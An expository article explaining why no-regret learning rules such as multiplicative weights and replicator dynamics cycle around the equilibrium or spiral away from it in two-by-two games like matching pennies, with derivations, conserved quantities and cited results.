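# Why no-regret learning can cycle or become chaotic in small games

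## What no-regret learning guarantees, and what it leaves open

No-regret learning is a family of methods for making the same kind of decision repeatedly, using only past results. These methods guarantee that, in the long run, no single action played every time would have earned the player noticeably more per round than the method did. This holds against any opponent, even a hostile one, and requires no assumptions about how the opponent behaves. The methods date from the 1950s. Economists use them to model how people adapt, and computer scientists use them to compute equilibria and build poker-playing programs.

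When every player uses no-regret learning, each player's guarantee still holds, but their strategies need not settle. Play can circle an equilibrium forever, spiral away from it or become chaotic, even with two players who have two actions each. This is possible because the guarantee concerns total payoffs over many rounds, not the order in which strategies follow one another.

### Two-by-two games

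A two-by-two game has a row player and a column player, two actions for each, and payoffs to both players for all four combinations of actions. The standard example is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails; row wins 1 from column if the coins match, and column wins 1 from row if they differ. Players may also randomize. A pure strategy puts all its probability on one action, and any other strategy is mixed. Row plays its first action (heads in matching pennies) with probability x, and column plays its first action with probability y.

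A best response is a strategy that earns the most against what the other player is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because the loser could always have won by showing the other side. Its only equilibrium is mixed, with each player showing heads with probability 1/2.

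Eight payoffs define such a game, but learners respond only to differences between them. Let A₁₂ be row's payoff when row plays action 1 and column plays action 2, and so on, and let B stand for column's payoffs in the same way. By playing action 1 instead of action 2, row gains A₁₁ − A₂₁ when column plays 1 and A₁₂ − A₂₂ when column plays 2. Weighting the two cases by y and 1 − y and collecting terms gives

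row's advantage = m(y − y*), with m = A₁₁ − A₂₁ − A₁₂ + A₂₂ and y* = (A₂₂ − A₁₂)/m.

The same steps for column give

column's advantage = k(x − x*), with k = B₁₁ − B₁₂ − B₂₁ + B₂₂ and x* = (B₂₂ − B₂₁)/k.

The four numbers m, k, x* and y* therefore determine the players' strategic incentives. The interaction coefficients m and k measure how strongly each player's preference depends on the other's behavior. Row is indifferent between its actions when column plays the mix y*, and column is indifferent when row plays x*. If x* and y* both lie strictly between 0 and 1, they form the mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, m = 4, k = −4 and x* = y* = 1/2. If column plays heads 80% of the time, row's advantage from playing heads over tails is 4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.2. This matches the direct calculation, in which heads earns 0.6 on average and tails loses 0.6.

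If row receives a bonus whenever column plays heads, regardless of row's own action, m and y* stay the same. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, call two games that differ only in this way strategically equivalent, and point out that nobody watching the players could tell which one they were playing. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant greater than 1 also leaves the equilibria unchanged, but that player then reacts more strongly, and the path of play can change.

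Leaving ties aside, the four numbers sort every two-by-two game into one of three classes. If y* lies outside 0 to 1, row's advantage never changes sign, so row has a dominant action, one that is better whatever column does. Column best-responds to that action, which gives the game a single pure equilibrium. Games in which either player has a dominant action are called dominance-solvable, and the prisoner's dilemma is a famous example. If x* and y* both lie between 0 and 1, the class depends on the signs of m and k. Equal signs make a coordination game, in which both players want to match (m and k positive), or an anticoordination game, in which both want to differ (m and k negative). Opposite signs make a cyclic game, in which one player wants to match and the other to differ. At every pure combination, one of them wants to switch, so the best responses cycle through all four combinations.

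| Class | Example | m | k | x* | y* | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-solvable | payoffs (5, 3), (−1, 2) / (0, −1), (−2, −3) | 4 | −1 | 2 | −1/4 | one, pure |
| Coordination | payoffs (5, 2), (−1, 1) / (0, −3), (3, 4) | 9 | 8 | 7/8 | 4/9 | two pure, one mixed |
| Anticoordination | two drivers at a crossing | −100 | −100 | 1/100 | 1/100 | two pure, one mixed |
| Cyclic | matching pennies | 4 | −4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | one, mixed |

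The first two examples, written row by row with the row player's payoff first, come from *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* by Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017). Their parameters A and C are m and k up to a factor of four. They call the cyclic class "discoordination", and one of their examples of it, with m = 11 and k = −8, is not zero-sum. Of the 16 ways to order the payoffs that the two players compare, 12 give dominance-solvable games and two give cyclic games. Drawing all eight payoffs independently from one continuous distribution therefore gives a cyclic game with probability 1/8.

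Failures to converge are concentrated in that eighth. It contains no symmetric games, which look the same to both players, because symmetry makes k and m equal, so they have the same sign. Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025) proved in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2 × 2 Games* that multiplicative weights, the learning rule defined next, converges to a Nash equilibrium in every symmetric two-by-two game except a few degenerate cases, provided the step size is small enough.

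### The learning rules

In each round, both players simultaneously choose a mixed strategy. Each then learns what either of its own actions would have earned on average against the other's strategy. The players don't draw actions at random from their strategies, so any irregularity in play comes from the rules alone. They also get more information than real players, who often see only the payoff of the action they took.

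Multiplicative weights, which also goes by the names Hedge and exponential weights, multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of step size times payoff and then rescales. Let u₁ and u₂ be the payoffs of row's two actions in the round, and let η be the step size, which sets how strongly one round's payoffs change the next round's strategy. Row's next strategy x′ is

x′ = x·e^(ηu₁) / (x·e^(ηu₁) + (1 − x)·e^(ηu₂)).

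Dividing x′ by 1 − x′ cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves a sum:

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) + η·m(y − y*).

The log-odds of x are ln(x/(1 − x)), which is 0 at x = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. In log-odds, the rule only adds up payoff advantages, and column's log-odds likewise change by η·k(x − x*). These two additions and the conversion back to probabilities are the entire dynamics. In matching pennies with x = 0.5, y = 0.8 and η = 0.1, one update raises row's log-odds from 0 to 0.12 and x to 0.530.

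Follow-the-regularized-leader is the wider family. The player chooses the strategy that would have earned the most so far, after subtracting a penalty h for extreme strategies. With D for the running total of row's advantage m(y − y*), the rule is

x′ = the value of x that maximizes x·D − h(x)/η.

At the maximum, the slope of the penalty h equals ηD. If h is the entropy penalty x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), its slope is the log-odds, so the rule is multiplicative weights started from 1/2. If h is the quadratic penalty (x − 1/2)²/2, the rule is x′ = 1/2 + ηD, cut off at 0 and 1.

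Gradient ascent moves the probability itself in the direction that raises the expected payoff:

x′ = x + η·m(y − y*), cut off at 0 and 1.

In the round above, gradient ascent would move the strategy from 0.5 to 0.62. It matches follow-the-regularized-leader with a quadratic regularizer until a strategy reaches 0 or 1. At that point gradient ascent discards the overshoot, whereas follow-the-regularized-leader keeps it in D, and the strategy doesn't move again until later payoffs cancel it.

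Replicator dynamics is what remains of multiplicative weights when the step size shrinks towards zero and each round counts as η units of time. Log-odds then change at the rate m(y − y*). Near x, a small change in probability is x(1 − x) times the change in log-odds, so

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·m(y − y*) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)·k(x − x*).

Biologists arrived at these equations separately, as a description of how the shares of competing types in a population rise and fall.

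### Regret and its bound

Regret is the total payoff that the best single fixed action would have earned against the other player's actual moves, minus the total that the learner earned. Suppose row plays heads with probability 1/2 over many rounds while column shows heads 60% of the time. Row earns 0 per round on average, but always playing heads would have earned 0.2, so row's average regret is 0.2. A rule is no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero against every possible sequence of opposing play.

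The bound for multiplicative weights takes only a few lines. Take K actions, payoffs that span a range of width r (r = 2 in matching pennies), and a learner that starts from the even mixture. Let S be the average, over the K actions, of e raised to η times the action's total payoff so far. The best action alone accounts for a K-th part of that average, so ln S is at least η times the best total, minus ln K. On the other side, each round multiplies S by the average of e^(ηu) under the learner's current strategy, and an inequality due to Hoeffding caps the logarithm of that factor at η times the learner's expected payoff plus η²r²/8. Adding up T rounds and dividing by η gives

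regret ≤ (ln K)/η + η·r²·T/8.

The first term is the regret from starting in ignorance, and it falls as the step grows. The second is the regret from overreacting to each round. A learner that knows T in advance can balance the two. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the best step is √(8 ln K/T) and the bound becomes √((T/2) ln K). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) presents the result in this form. For 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, the balanced step is about 0.012 and the regret is at most 118, or 0.012 per round.

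If the step stays fixed as T grows, the second term leaves an average regret of up to η·r²/8, which is η/2 in matching pennies. Actual regret can come close to this bound. Suppose column alternates heads and tails, starting with heads, while row uses multiplicative weights from x = 1/2. After each heads, row's log-odds rise from 0 to 2η. Row then loses about η against tails, and its log-odds return to 0. Any fixed action would have broken even, so row's average loss equals its average regret. With η = 0.1, row loses an average of 0.0498 per round forever, against a bound of 0.05.

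So multiplicative weights with a fixed step is not strictly a no-regret rule, as Wang and colleagues also remark. It becomes one only if the step shrinks. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives the standard step for payoffs between 0 and 1, which is 2√(ln K/t) in round t. This keeps regret below √(T ln K) at every horizon T, and T need not be known in advance.

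Many of the chaos theorems, including those for road networks, where the step is also large, assume a fixed step η, so they describe learners whose average regret levels off at something of order η. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, extend part of their analysis to steps that shrink slowly, roughly as 1/√t. Even bounded total regret does not guarantee convergence. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, show that in continuous time the whole follow-the-regularized-leader family has an average regret of at most a constant divided by t. For replicator dynamics with two actions, started from the even mixture, the constant is ln 2, or about 0.7, yet replicator dynamics can cycle in matching pennies.

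### Where average play goes

Low regret for every player puts some constraints on their joint behavior. Their average joint play is the probability distribution over the four action pairs obtained by averaging each pair's probability over all rounds. This distribution can be correlated even though the players randomize independently within each round. For example, if both play heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds, the average puts probability 1/2 on each matching pair and 0 on the others.

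A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over action pairs such that no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. By a classical theorem, the average joint play of no-regret learners approaches the set of these distributions. The proof follows directly from the definitions. Under the average joint play, a player's expected gain from switching to a fixed action is the average gain from that switch over all rounds, which is the player's average regret against that action. After T rounds, the error is therefore at most the largest total regret of any player divided by T, as *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes.

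In large games, the set of coarse correlated equilibria can be too wide to be very useful. Some of these equilibria put all their weight on dominated actions, which no sensible player would choose, and Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret rules that converge to such outcomes. This cannot happen when each player has only two actions.

The tighter notion is Aumann's correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws an action pair from the distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player, after hearing its recommendation, would gain by disobeying. Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022) illustrate this in *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* with two drivers at a crossing. Each driver gets 1 for going while the other stops, 0 for stopping, and −99 for a crash. A traffic light that shows green to one driver and red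 to the other, with equal probability, is a correlated equilibrium, since the driver who sees red would crash by going and the driver who sees green would gain nothing by stopping.

The matching measure for a learner is swap regret, which compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another of its choice. With two actions, this adds almost nothing to ordinary regret, also called external regret. Always playing action 1 differs from what the learner did only in moving the probability it put on action 2 to action 1. Regret against action 1 is therefore exactly the gain from replacing 2 with 1, and regret against action 2 is the gain from replacing 1 with 2. As *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) explains, swap regret adds up the gains from the separate replacements, while what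 most authors now call internal regret takes only the largest. With two actions, internal regret equals external regret whenever external regret is positive, and swap regret is at most twice as large. All three vanish together, so in two-by-two games the coarse correlated equilibria are the same as the correlated equilibria.

In a cyclic game there is only one. Let p₁₂ be the probability of the pair in which row plays 1 and column plays 2, and so on. Each player can receive two recommendations, and each recommendation brings one inequality. For m > 0 and k < 0 these are:

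- row, told 1, obeys: p₁₁(1 − y*) ≥ p₁₂ · y*
- row, told 2, obeys: p₂₂ · y* ≥ p₂₁(1 − y*)
- column, told 1, obeys: p₂₁ · x* ≥ p₁₁(1 − x*)
- column, told 2, obeys: p₁₂(1 − x*) ≥ p₂₂ · x*

Put a = (1 − y*)/y* and b = x*/(1 − x*). The four inequalities then link into a chain that bites its own tail:

p₁₂ ≤ a·p₁₁ ≤ a·b·p₂₁ ≤ b·p₂₂ ≤ p₁₂.

Since the chain ends where it began, every inequality in it must be an equality. This fixes the ratios between the four probabilities, and because they add up to 1, p₁₁ must be x* · y*, p₂₁ must be (1 − x*) · y*, and likewise for the rest. The mixed Nash equilibrium is therefore the only distribution that satisfies the chain. If m < 0 and k > 0, relabeling one player's actions gives the case above. In matching pennies, a = b = 1, so all four probabilities are 1/4.

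When m and k have the same sign, the inequalities no longer form a circle, and many correlated equilibria can satisfy them. In *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games*, Calvó-Armengol found that the correlated equilibria of coordination and anticoordination games form a solid with five corners, while "competitive" games, his name for the cyclic class, have only one correlated equilibrium. Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026) find the same division in *On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games*. Ties aside, the set for a two-by-two game is either a single point or a three-dimensional double pyramid.

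In every cyclic two-by-two game, zero-sum or not, the average joint play of no-regret players converges to the Nash equilibrium, even if the play itself does not. If the average regret levels off at ε instead of falling to zero, each inequality can fail by at most ε, and in matching pennies no two of the four outcome frequencies can differ by more than 3ε/2. With a fixed step of 0.1, ε is at most 0.05 in the long run, so the frequencies can differ by at most 0.075.

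Outside this class, whether the averages approach a Nash equilibrium depends on the game. They still do in two-player zero-sum games of any size. MacQueen's *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that in these games a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε yields separate strategies that form a Nash equilibrium with error 2ε. In general games with more actions, the averages can keep moving. The four-step cycle of best responses is a special case. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) cites a theorem of Krishna and Sjöström about fictitious play in continuous time, where each player best-responds to the other's average play so far. If such play follows a cycle of more than four steps in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium, the average does not converge.

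### Average play and actual play

The time average is the mean of all the strategies played so far, and the last iterate is the strategy played now. A sequence in which x alternates between 0.01 and 0.99 has the same time average as one in which x stays at 0.5. Regret theorems constrain only the time average, and better regret bounds do not remove this limitation. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) gives a rule that keeps total regret below a fixed constant for all time when all players use it, so average joint play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria at the rate 1/T. But Piliouras and colleagues prove that play can be chaotic in very small games even when swap regret per round is of the optimal order 1/T.

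Someone who runs the learning rules only to compute an equilibrium can keep the average strategy and discard the path, but the path matters to someone who has to live with it, such as a driver on a congested road. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) shows that when strategies average out to the equilibrium, any quantity that is linear in the strategy averages to its equilibrium value. A convex quantity, such as a travel time that rises ever more steeply with traffic, can average to more than its equilibrium value but not less.

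In dynamical systems, a fixed point is a pair of strategies that the rule leaves unchanged. It is attracting if play that starts nearby converges to it, and repelling if play that starts nearby, however close, moves some fixed distance away. The mixed equilibrium is a fixed point of all the rules above, since both advantages are zero there. The four pure corners are also fixed points under multiplicative weights, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, but none of them is an equilibrium in a cyclic game.

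A neutral orbit is a closed loop that does not attract nearby paths. After a small push, play follows a neighboring loop from then on. A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby paths approach, so the effect of a small push dies out, apart from a possible shift in timing. The two can look identical on a plot of a few hundred rounds.

Li–Yorke chaos can occur in a map that takes one number to the next, such as today's share of drivers on a road to tomorrow's. A map with this kind of chaos has orbits of every period and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly draw together and separate. Finding one orbit of period three is enough to prove it. The uncountable set may still be so thin that a starting point picked at random misses it and leads to an ordinary repeating cycle. Bielawski and colleagues show cases in which chaotic and stable behavior coexist.

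Lyapunov chaos means that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Cheung and Piliouras measure it by the Lyapunov time, which is how long two paths that start a tiny distance apart stay within twice that distance. They measure distance between accumulated payoffs, so for two actions the natural scale is log-odds. Near the edge of the strategy space, two paths can separate widely on that scale while the probabilities barely differ. For example, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.999999 are almost seven units of log-odds apart.

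## Matching pennies in continuous time: play circles the equilibrium

The simplest case in which no-regret learners fail to settle is matching pennies under replicator dynamics, the small-step limit of multiplicative weights. With m = 4, k = −4 and x* = y* = 1/2, the equations are

dx/dt = 4x(1 − x)(y − 1/2) and dy/dt = −4y(1 − y)(x − 1/2).

Suppose row starts at x = 0.5 and column at y = 0.8. Column plays heads more than half the time, so row, who wants to match, moves towards heads. As soon as x exceeds 0.5, column, who wants to differ, moves towards tails. Row keeps moving towards heads until y falls to 0.5, when x is 0.8. Column continues towards tails, and once y drops below 0.5, row turns back towards tails. After four of these quarter turns, both players are exactly where they started.

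This description would also fit a path that spirals inwards or outwards. The proof that play returns exactly to its starting point uses a quantity that stays constant along the path.

### The conserved quantity

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a player with two actions,

KL(x*‖x) = x* ln(x*/x) + (1 − x*) ln((1 − x*)/(1 − x)).

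The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(x* ‖ x) is 0 when x = x* and grows without limit as x approaches 0 or 1. In matching pennies it is 0.22 at x = 0.8 and 1.61 at x = 0.99.

The slope of KL(x*‖x) with respect to x is (x − x*)/(x(1 − x)). Under replicator dynamics, x changes at the rate x(1 − x)·m(y − y*). Multiplying the two cancels x(1 − x), and the same steps work for column:

rate of change of KL(x*‖x) = m(x − x*)(y − y*)

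rate of change of KL(y*‖y) = k(x − x*)(y − y*).

Both divergences change in proportion to the same product. In a cyclic game m and k have opposite signs, so one divergence rises while the other falls, and the weights |k| and |m| make the two changes cancel. Therefore

H = |k|·KL(x*‖x) + |m|·KL(y*‖y)

never changes.

Both terms of H are strictly convex and reach their minimum of 0 at the equilibrium. H therefore rises from 0 to infinity along any straight line out from the equilibrium, taking each value once, so the points that share a value of H form a single closed loop. The equilibrium is the only fixed point inside the square, so play can't stop on the loop and must go all the way round. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which models ethics in the drug industry, proves in much the same way that every orbit of a two-by-two replicator system of this type is periodic.

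In matching pennies, constant H means that x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) is constant. Its value at (x, y) = (0.5, 0.8) is 0.04. When y reaches 1/2, x(1 − x) must be 0.16, so x is 0.8 or 0.2.

If m and k have the same sign, the difference |k|·KL(x*‖x) − |m|·KL(y*‖y) stays constant instead. Its level curves are open and run out to the edge of the square, so in coordination games play heads for a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point rather than cycling.

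### How long a lap takes, and what it averages to

Close to the equilibrium, the loops are ellipses, and play turns at √(|mk| x*(1 − x*) y*(1 − y*)) radians per unit of time. In matching pennies this rate is 1, so a tiny loop takes 2π ≈ 6.28 units of time. With a step size of 0.1, that is about 63 rounds.

Larger loops take longer. Write a and b for half the log-odds of x and y. The matching pennies equations become da/dt = tanh b and db/dt = −tanh a, and cosh a · cosh b stays constant. Eliminating b leaves an integral with an exact answer. If X is the largest value that x reaches,

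lap time = 2π / M(1, 2√(X(1 − X))),

where M is the arithmetic–geometric mean, the number reached by repeatedly replacing a pair of numbers with their average and the square root of their product.

| Largest x on the loop | Lap time |
|---|---|
| just above 0.5 | 6.28 |
| 0.8 | 7.00 |
| 0.99 | 12.08 |
| 0.999 | 16.60 |

A lap takes about 4.6 units of time longer on an orbit ten times closer to the edge, so the lap time has no upper limit. This happens only with learners who respond to expected payoffs. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) studies players who respond instead to the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities. These players also circle in matching pennies, but every lap takes the same time, so lap times could be used to distinguish the two kinds of learner.

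Over a full lap, x and y average to exactly x* and y*. The log-odds of x change at the rate m(y − y*) and end the lap where they began, so y − y* averages to 0. The same argument for the log-odds of y gives the average of x. The logarithm of x also returns to its starting value, and it changes at the rate (1 − x)·m(y − y*), so (1 − x)(y − y*) averages to 0. Since y − y* averages to 0, x(y − y*) does too, and xy therefore averages to x*y*.

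At the end of every lap, then, average joint play is exactly the equilibrium distribution. Both players have earned their equilibrium payoffs on average and have exactly zero regret, since the best fixed action would have earned the same. Their current strategies are still as far from equilibrium as when they started.

### A cyclic game that is not zero-sum

Nothing in the derivation requires one player's gain to be the other's loss. Take the cyclic example from Pangallo and colleagues, with the row player's payoff first in each pair:

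| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 4, −3 | −1, −2 |
| Row plays 2 | −3, 2 | 3, −5 |

The two payoffs add up to 1, −3, −1 or −2, depending on the outcome. The formulas for the four numbers give

m = 4 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 11 and y* = (3 + 1)/11 = 4/11

k = −3 + 2 − 2 − 5 = −8 and x* = (−5 − 2)/(−8) = 7/8.

The conserved quantity is 8·KL(7/8‖x) + 11·KL(4/11‖y). Dropping the constants and taking the exponential turns this into a product with whole-number powers:

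x⁷(1 − x)·y⁴(1 − y)⁷ stays constant.

Suppose both players start at 1/2. The product is then 1/2¹⁹, so x swings between 0.467 and 0.997 and y between 0.094 and 0.716. The loop is lopsided, but x still averages 7/8 and y 4/11 over each lap. Row earns an average of 9/11 and column −19/8, which are their payoffs at the mixed equilibrium.

### Every cyclic game is a rescaled zero-sum game

The example has a zero-sum game hidden inside it. Multiply row's payoffs by 8 and column's by 11. Row's payoffs become 32 and −8 in the top row, and −24 and 24 in the bottom row. Now subtract 25 from row's payoffs wherever column plays 1, and add 4 wherever column plays 2. These bonuses leave row's incentives unchanged. Do the same for column by adding 26 to its payoffs wherever row plays 1 and 27 wherever row plays 2. The result is

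| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 7, −7 | −4, 4 |
| Row plays 2 | −49, 49 | 28, −28 |

The same method works for every cyclic two-by-two game. Multiplying row's payoffs by |k| and column's by |m| makes the two interaction coefficients equal and opposite. Removing the bonuses then leaves row with an expected payoff of mk(x − x*)(y − y*), up to sign, and column with the negative of that.

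Larger games need not have this property. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) traces the idea to Moulin and Vial, who in 1978 characterized the two-player games strategically equivalent to zero-sum games and called them "strategically zero-sum".

Rescaling changes the path because it speeds up each player's learning. In the rescaled game, KL(7/8‖x) + KL(4/11‖y) stays constant. This sum weights the two terms equally, so the loops have a different shape, but they are still closed.

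### Recurrence under every regularizer

Replicator dynamics is one member of the follow-the-regularized-leader family, and the same argument works for the others. Let D be a player's running total of payoff advantage, with the step size absorbed into the unit of time. Let h*(D) be the largest value of x·D − h(x), where h is the penalty for extreme strategies. The slope of h* at D is the maximizing x, which is the strategy the player uses. So h*(D) − x*·D changes at the rate (x − x*)·m(y − y*), as the KL divergence did, and the same weights |k| and |m| make the two players' changes cancel. With the entropy penalty, h*(D) − x*·D is the KL divergence plus a constant.

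With the quadratic penalty, the conserved quantity is |k|(x − x*)² + |m|(y − y*)² as long as both strategies stay strictly between 0 and 1. In matching pennies, the loops are then circles. The replicator loop through (0.5, 0.8) bulges towards the corners, where it is 0.316 from the center, compared with 0.3 at (0.5, 0.8).

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove the general result for two-player zero-sum games with any number of actions and a fully mixed equilibrium, meaning one that gives every action positive probability. Each player runs follow-the-regularized-leader in continuous time, with any penalty that is continuous, strictly convex and smooth away from the edges of the strategy space. The players may use different penalties. Almost every path is then Poincaré recurrent, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. A recurrent path need not be periodic,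 because it may never return exactly to its starting point, but it cannot converge. The theorem also holds when each player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive constant, so it covers every cyclic two-by-two game.

The proof uses two facts. First, the dynamics preserve volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences. When each player has two actions, this space is a plane whose coordinates are the two players' log-odds or their equivalents. Row's speed depends only on column's coordinate, and column's speed only on row's, so each player's motion shears a patch of starting points, changing its shape but not its area. (Area does change in the coordinates x and y.) Second, the conserved quantity keeps each path within a bounded region.

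The rest of the argument is Poincaré's recurrence theorem, from his 1890 work on the three-body problem. After each unit of time, the points that started in a small patch occupy a set called an image of the patch. These images all have the same volume and lie in one bounded region, so two of them must overlap. Running time backwards from that overlap shows that the original patch overlaps one of its later images.

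Volume preservation alone does not imply cycling, because it also holds in coordination games, where the log-odds go to infinity and play converges to a corner.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in zero-sum games without a fully mixed equilibrium, play instead approaches the set of strategies that use only actions played in some equilibrium. If the only equilibrium is pure, play converges to it.

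*No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) extends the recurrence result to all harmonic games, including those with more than two players. In a harmonic game, the players' incentives, suitably weighted, always cancel out around some fully mixed strategy profile. One of the paper's examples is a two-by-two game in which an army decides whether to attack a fortress and the fortress decides whether to prepare its defenses. The weights that make the incentives cancel are proportional to |k| for the army and |m| for the fortress, the same weights as in H. Coordination games also have a mixed equilibrium, but they are not harmonic because no positive weights make their incentives cancel.

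Small disturbances can break neutral loops. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) adds random noise to the payoffs in harmonic games. However weak the noise, play reaches any neighborhood of the edge in finite time on average, and the average time to come back is infinite. By contrast, Ota and Fujimoto (2025), in *The Hamiltonian of Poly-matrix Zero-sum Games*, add a small correction that makes the otherwise conserved quantity fall steadily, and play converges to the equilibrium. Replacing continuous time with separate rounds pushes play outwards, as noise does.

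### Why two players with two actions cannot be chaotic in continuous time

The conserved quantity rules out chaos in cyclic games, and the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules it out in every two-by-two game. By this theorem, if a smooth differential equation on a region of the plane has finitely many fixed points, every path that stays bounded away from the region's edge must, in the long run, settle at a fixed point, approach or follow a closed loop, or approach a chain of fixed points and the paths that connect them.

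Play cannot wander erratically here because a path in the plane cannot cross its own track, since the equations allow only one direction of travel at each point. Suppose a path crosses a short line segment, then crosses it again in the same direction at a different point. The stretch of path between the two crossings and the piece of segment between them form a closed loop. The path then stays on one side of this loop, so each later crossing lies further along the segment in the same direction. The crossings must therefore converge, which rules out erratic wandering. This argument fails in three dimensions, where a path can pass over or under its own track, and in discrete rounds, where it can jump across it.

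The theorem applies to two-by-two games because each player's state is a single number, the accumulated payoff advantage of one action over the other. A third action gives each player a second number, and chaos becomes possible even in continuous time. Adding players also adds dimensions, but some patterns of influence among players can still prevent chaos. *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2023) proves this for connected networks of any number of two-action players in which each player's payoffs depend on at most one other player. In these networks, continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader has the same three long-run possibilities as a system in the plane, provided the penalties are smooth and keep every action's probability above zero.

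The proof starts with players arranged in a ring, each influenced by the one before. A two-by-two game is the shortest such ring. A 1990 theorem of Mallet-Paret and Smith extends the Poincaré–Bendixson conclusion to these rings, provided each variable's influence on the next is never zero. In a game, that influence is the interaction coefficient times a positive slope, so the condition holds whenever the coefficient is not zero. If the coefficient is zero, the player's accumulated advantage changes at a constant rate or stays fixed. The proof then adds players outside the ring one at a time, which creates no new kind of long-run behavior.

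In one simulation, four players sit in a ring. The first and third try to match the player before them, and the second and fourth try to mismatch. Almost all starting points lead to one of two pure equilibria. Play cycles only from special sets of starting points, such as those where opposite players use identical strategies, which reduces the ring to two copies of matching pennies.

Without the limit of one influence per player, play can be more complicated. In a six-player example, two players each respond to two others, and the joint path can wind around the surface of a doughnut without ever closing. Czechowski and Piliouras also reproduce a system from Peixe and Rodrigues with three populations, each with two actions. Each population's payoffs depend on its own mix and on both of the other populations, and the system has a chaotic attractor for a wide range of one payoff parameter.

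## Matching pennies in rounds: play spirals away from the equilibrium

In continuous time, play follows closed loops around the equilibrium. In separate rounds, each player holds its strategy fixed for a whole round, learns the payoffs and then changes its strategy in one step. Each step lands slightly outside the loop that play was on, so the path spirals outward.

Let a and b be the log-odds of x and y. One round of multiplicative weights is

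a′ = a + η·m(y − y*) and b′ = b + η·k(x − x*).

### How fast the spiral turns and widens

Near the mixed equilibrium, a small change in a player's log-odds changes x by x*(1 − x*) times as much, and y by y*(1 − y*) times as much. Let u and v be the distances of a and b from their equilibrium values. Then

u′ = u + η·m·y*(1 − y*)·v and v′ = v + η·k·x*(1 − x*)·u.

Each round therefore multiplies the pair (u, v) by a two-by-two matrix with ones on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of this matrix give the stretching and turning per round, and they are 1 ± η√(mk·x*(1 − x*)·y*(1 − y*)). In a cyclic game mk is negative, so the square root is imaginary and the eigenvalues are

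1 ± iω, with ω = η√(|mk|·x*(1 − x*)·y*(1 − y*)).

The eigenvalues have absolute value √(1 + ω²), which is greater than 1 for every fixed step size, however small. If we measure distance on the scale that makes the small loops circles, each round turns play by almost exactly ω radians and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + ω²).

In matching pennies, ω equals η. With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by 0.5% per round and doubles in about 139 rounds. A lap takes 63 rounds and increases the distance by 37%. With η = 0.01, doubling takes about 13,900 rounds and each lap increases the distance by only 3%. A smaller step brings the path closer to a closed loop, but it still spirals outward.

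In the general-sum example of the last section, with m = 11, k = −8, x* = 7/8 and y* = 4/11, the formula gives ω ≈ 1.49η. With η = 0.1, play circles the equilibrium about once every 42 rounds, and its distance from it doubles about every 63 rounds.

These figures hold only near the equilibrium. Further out, each lap widens the spiral by a smaller proportion, but play still soon reaches extreme strategies. If play starts at x = 0.5 and y = 0.8 with η = 0.1, the column player's highest probability of heads rises to about 0.86 after one lap, 0.95 after three and 0.99 after five. The five laps take roughly 440 rounds.

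### Why play never turns back

The quantity H = |k|·KL(x*‖x) + |m|·KL(y*‖y), which is constant in continuous time, shows that play moves outwards from every starting point and for every step size. In log-odds, the slope of KL(x*‖x) is simply x − x*. This slope rises with a, so the divergence is a convex function of the log-odds, and the same holds for column. To first order, one round changes H by

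|k|(x − x*)·ηm(y − y*) + |m|(y − y*)·ηk(x − x*),

which is zero when m and k have opposite signs. The round therefore moves play along a tangent to the loop. A strictly convex function lies above its tangents, so H is larger at the end of every round than at the start, unless play is exactly at the equilibrium. In matching pennies, this means that x(1 − x)·y(1 − y) falls every round. From (0.5, 0.8) with η = 0.1, it falls from 0.04 to 0.03986 in the first round.

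H also grows without limit. If it stayed bounded, the path would remain in a closed region inside the square and keep returning close to some point there. Because H never falls, it would then have the same value at that point and one round later, which is possible only at the equilibrium, where H is 0. But H started above 0, so it can't stay bounded. Late in play, at least one player's strategy is therefore always close to pure.

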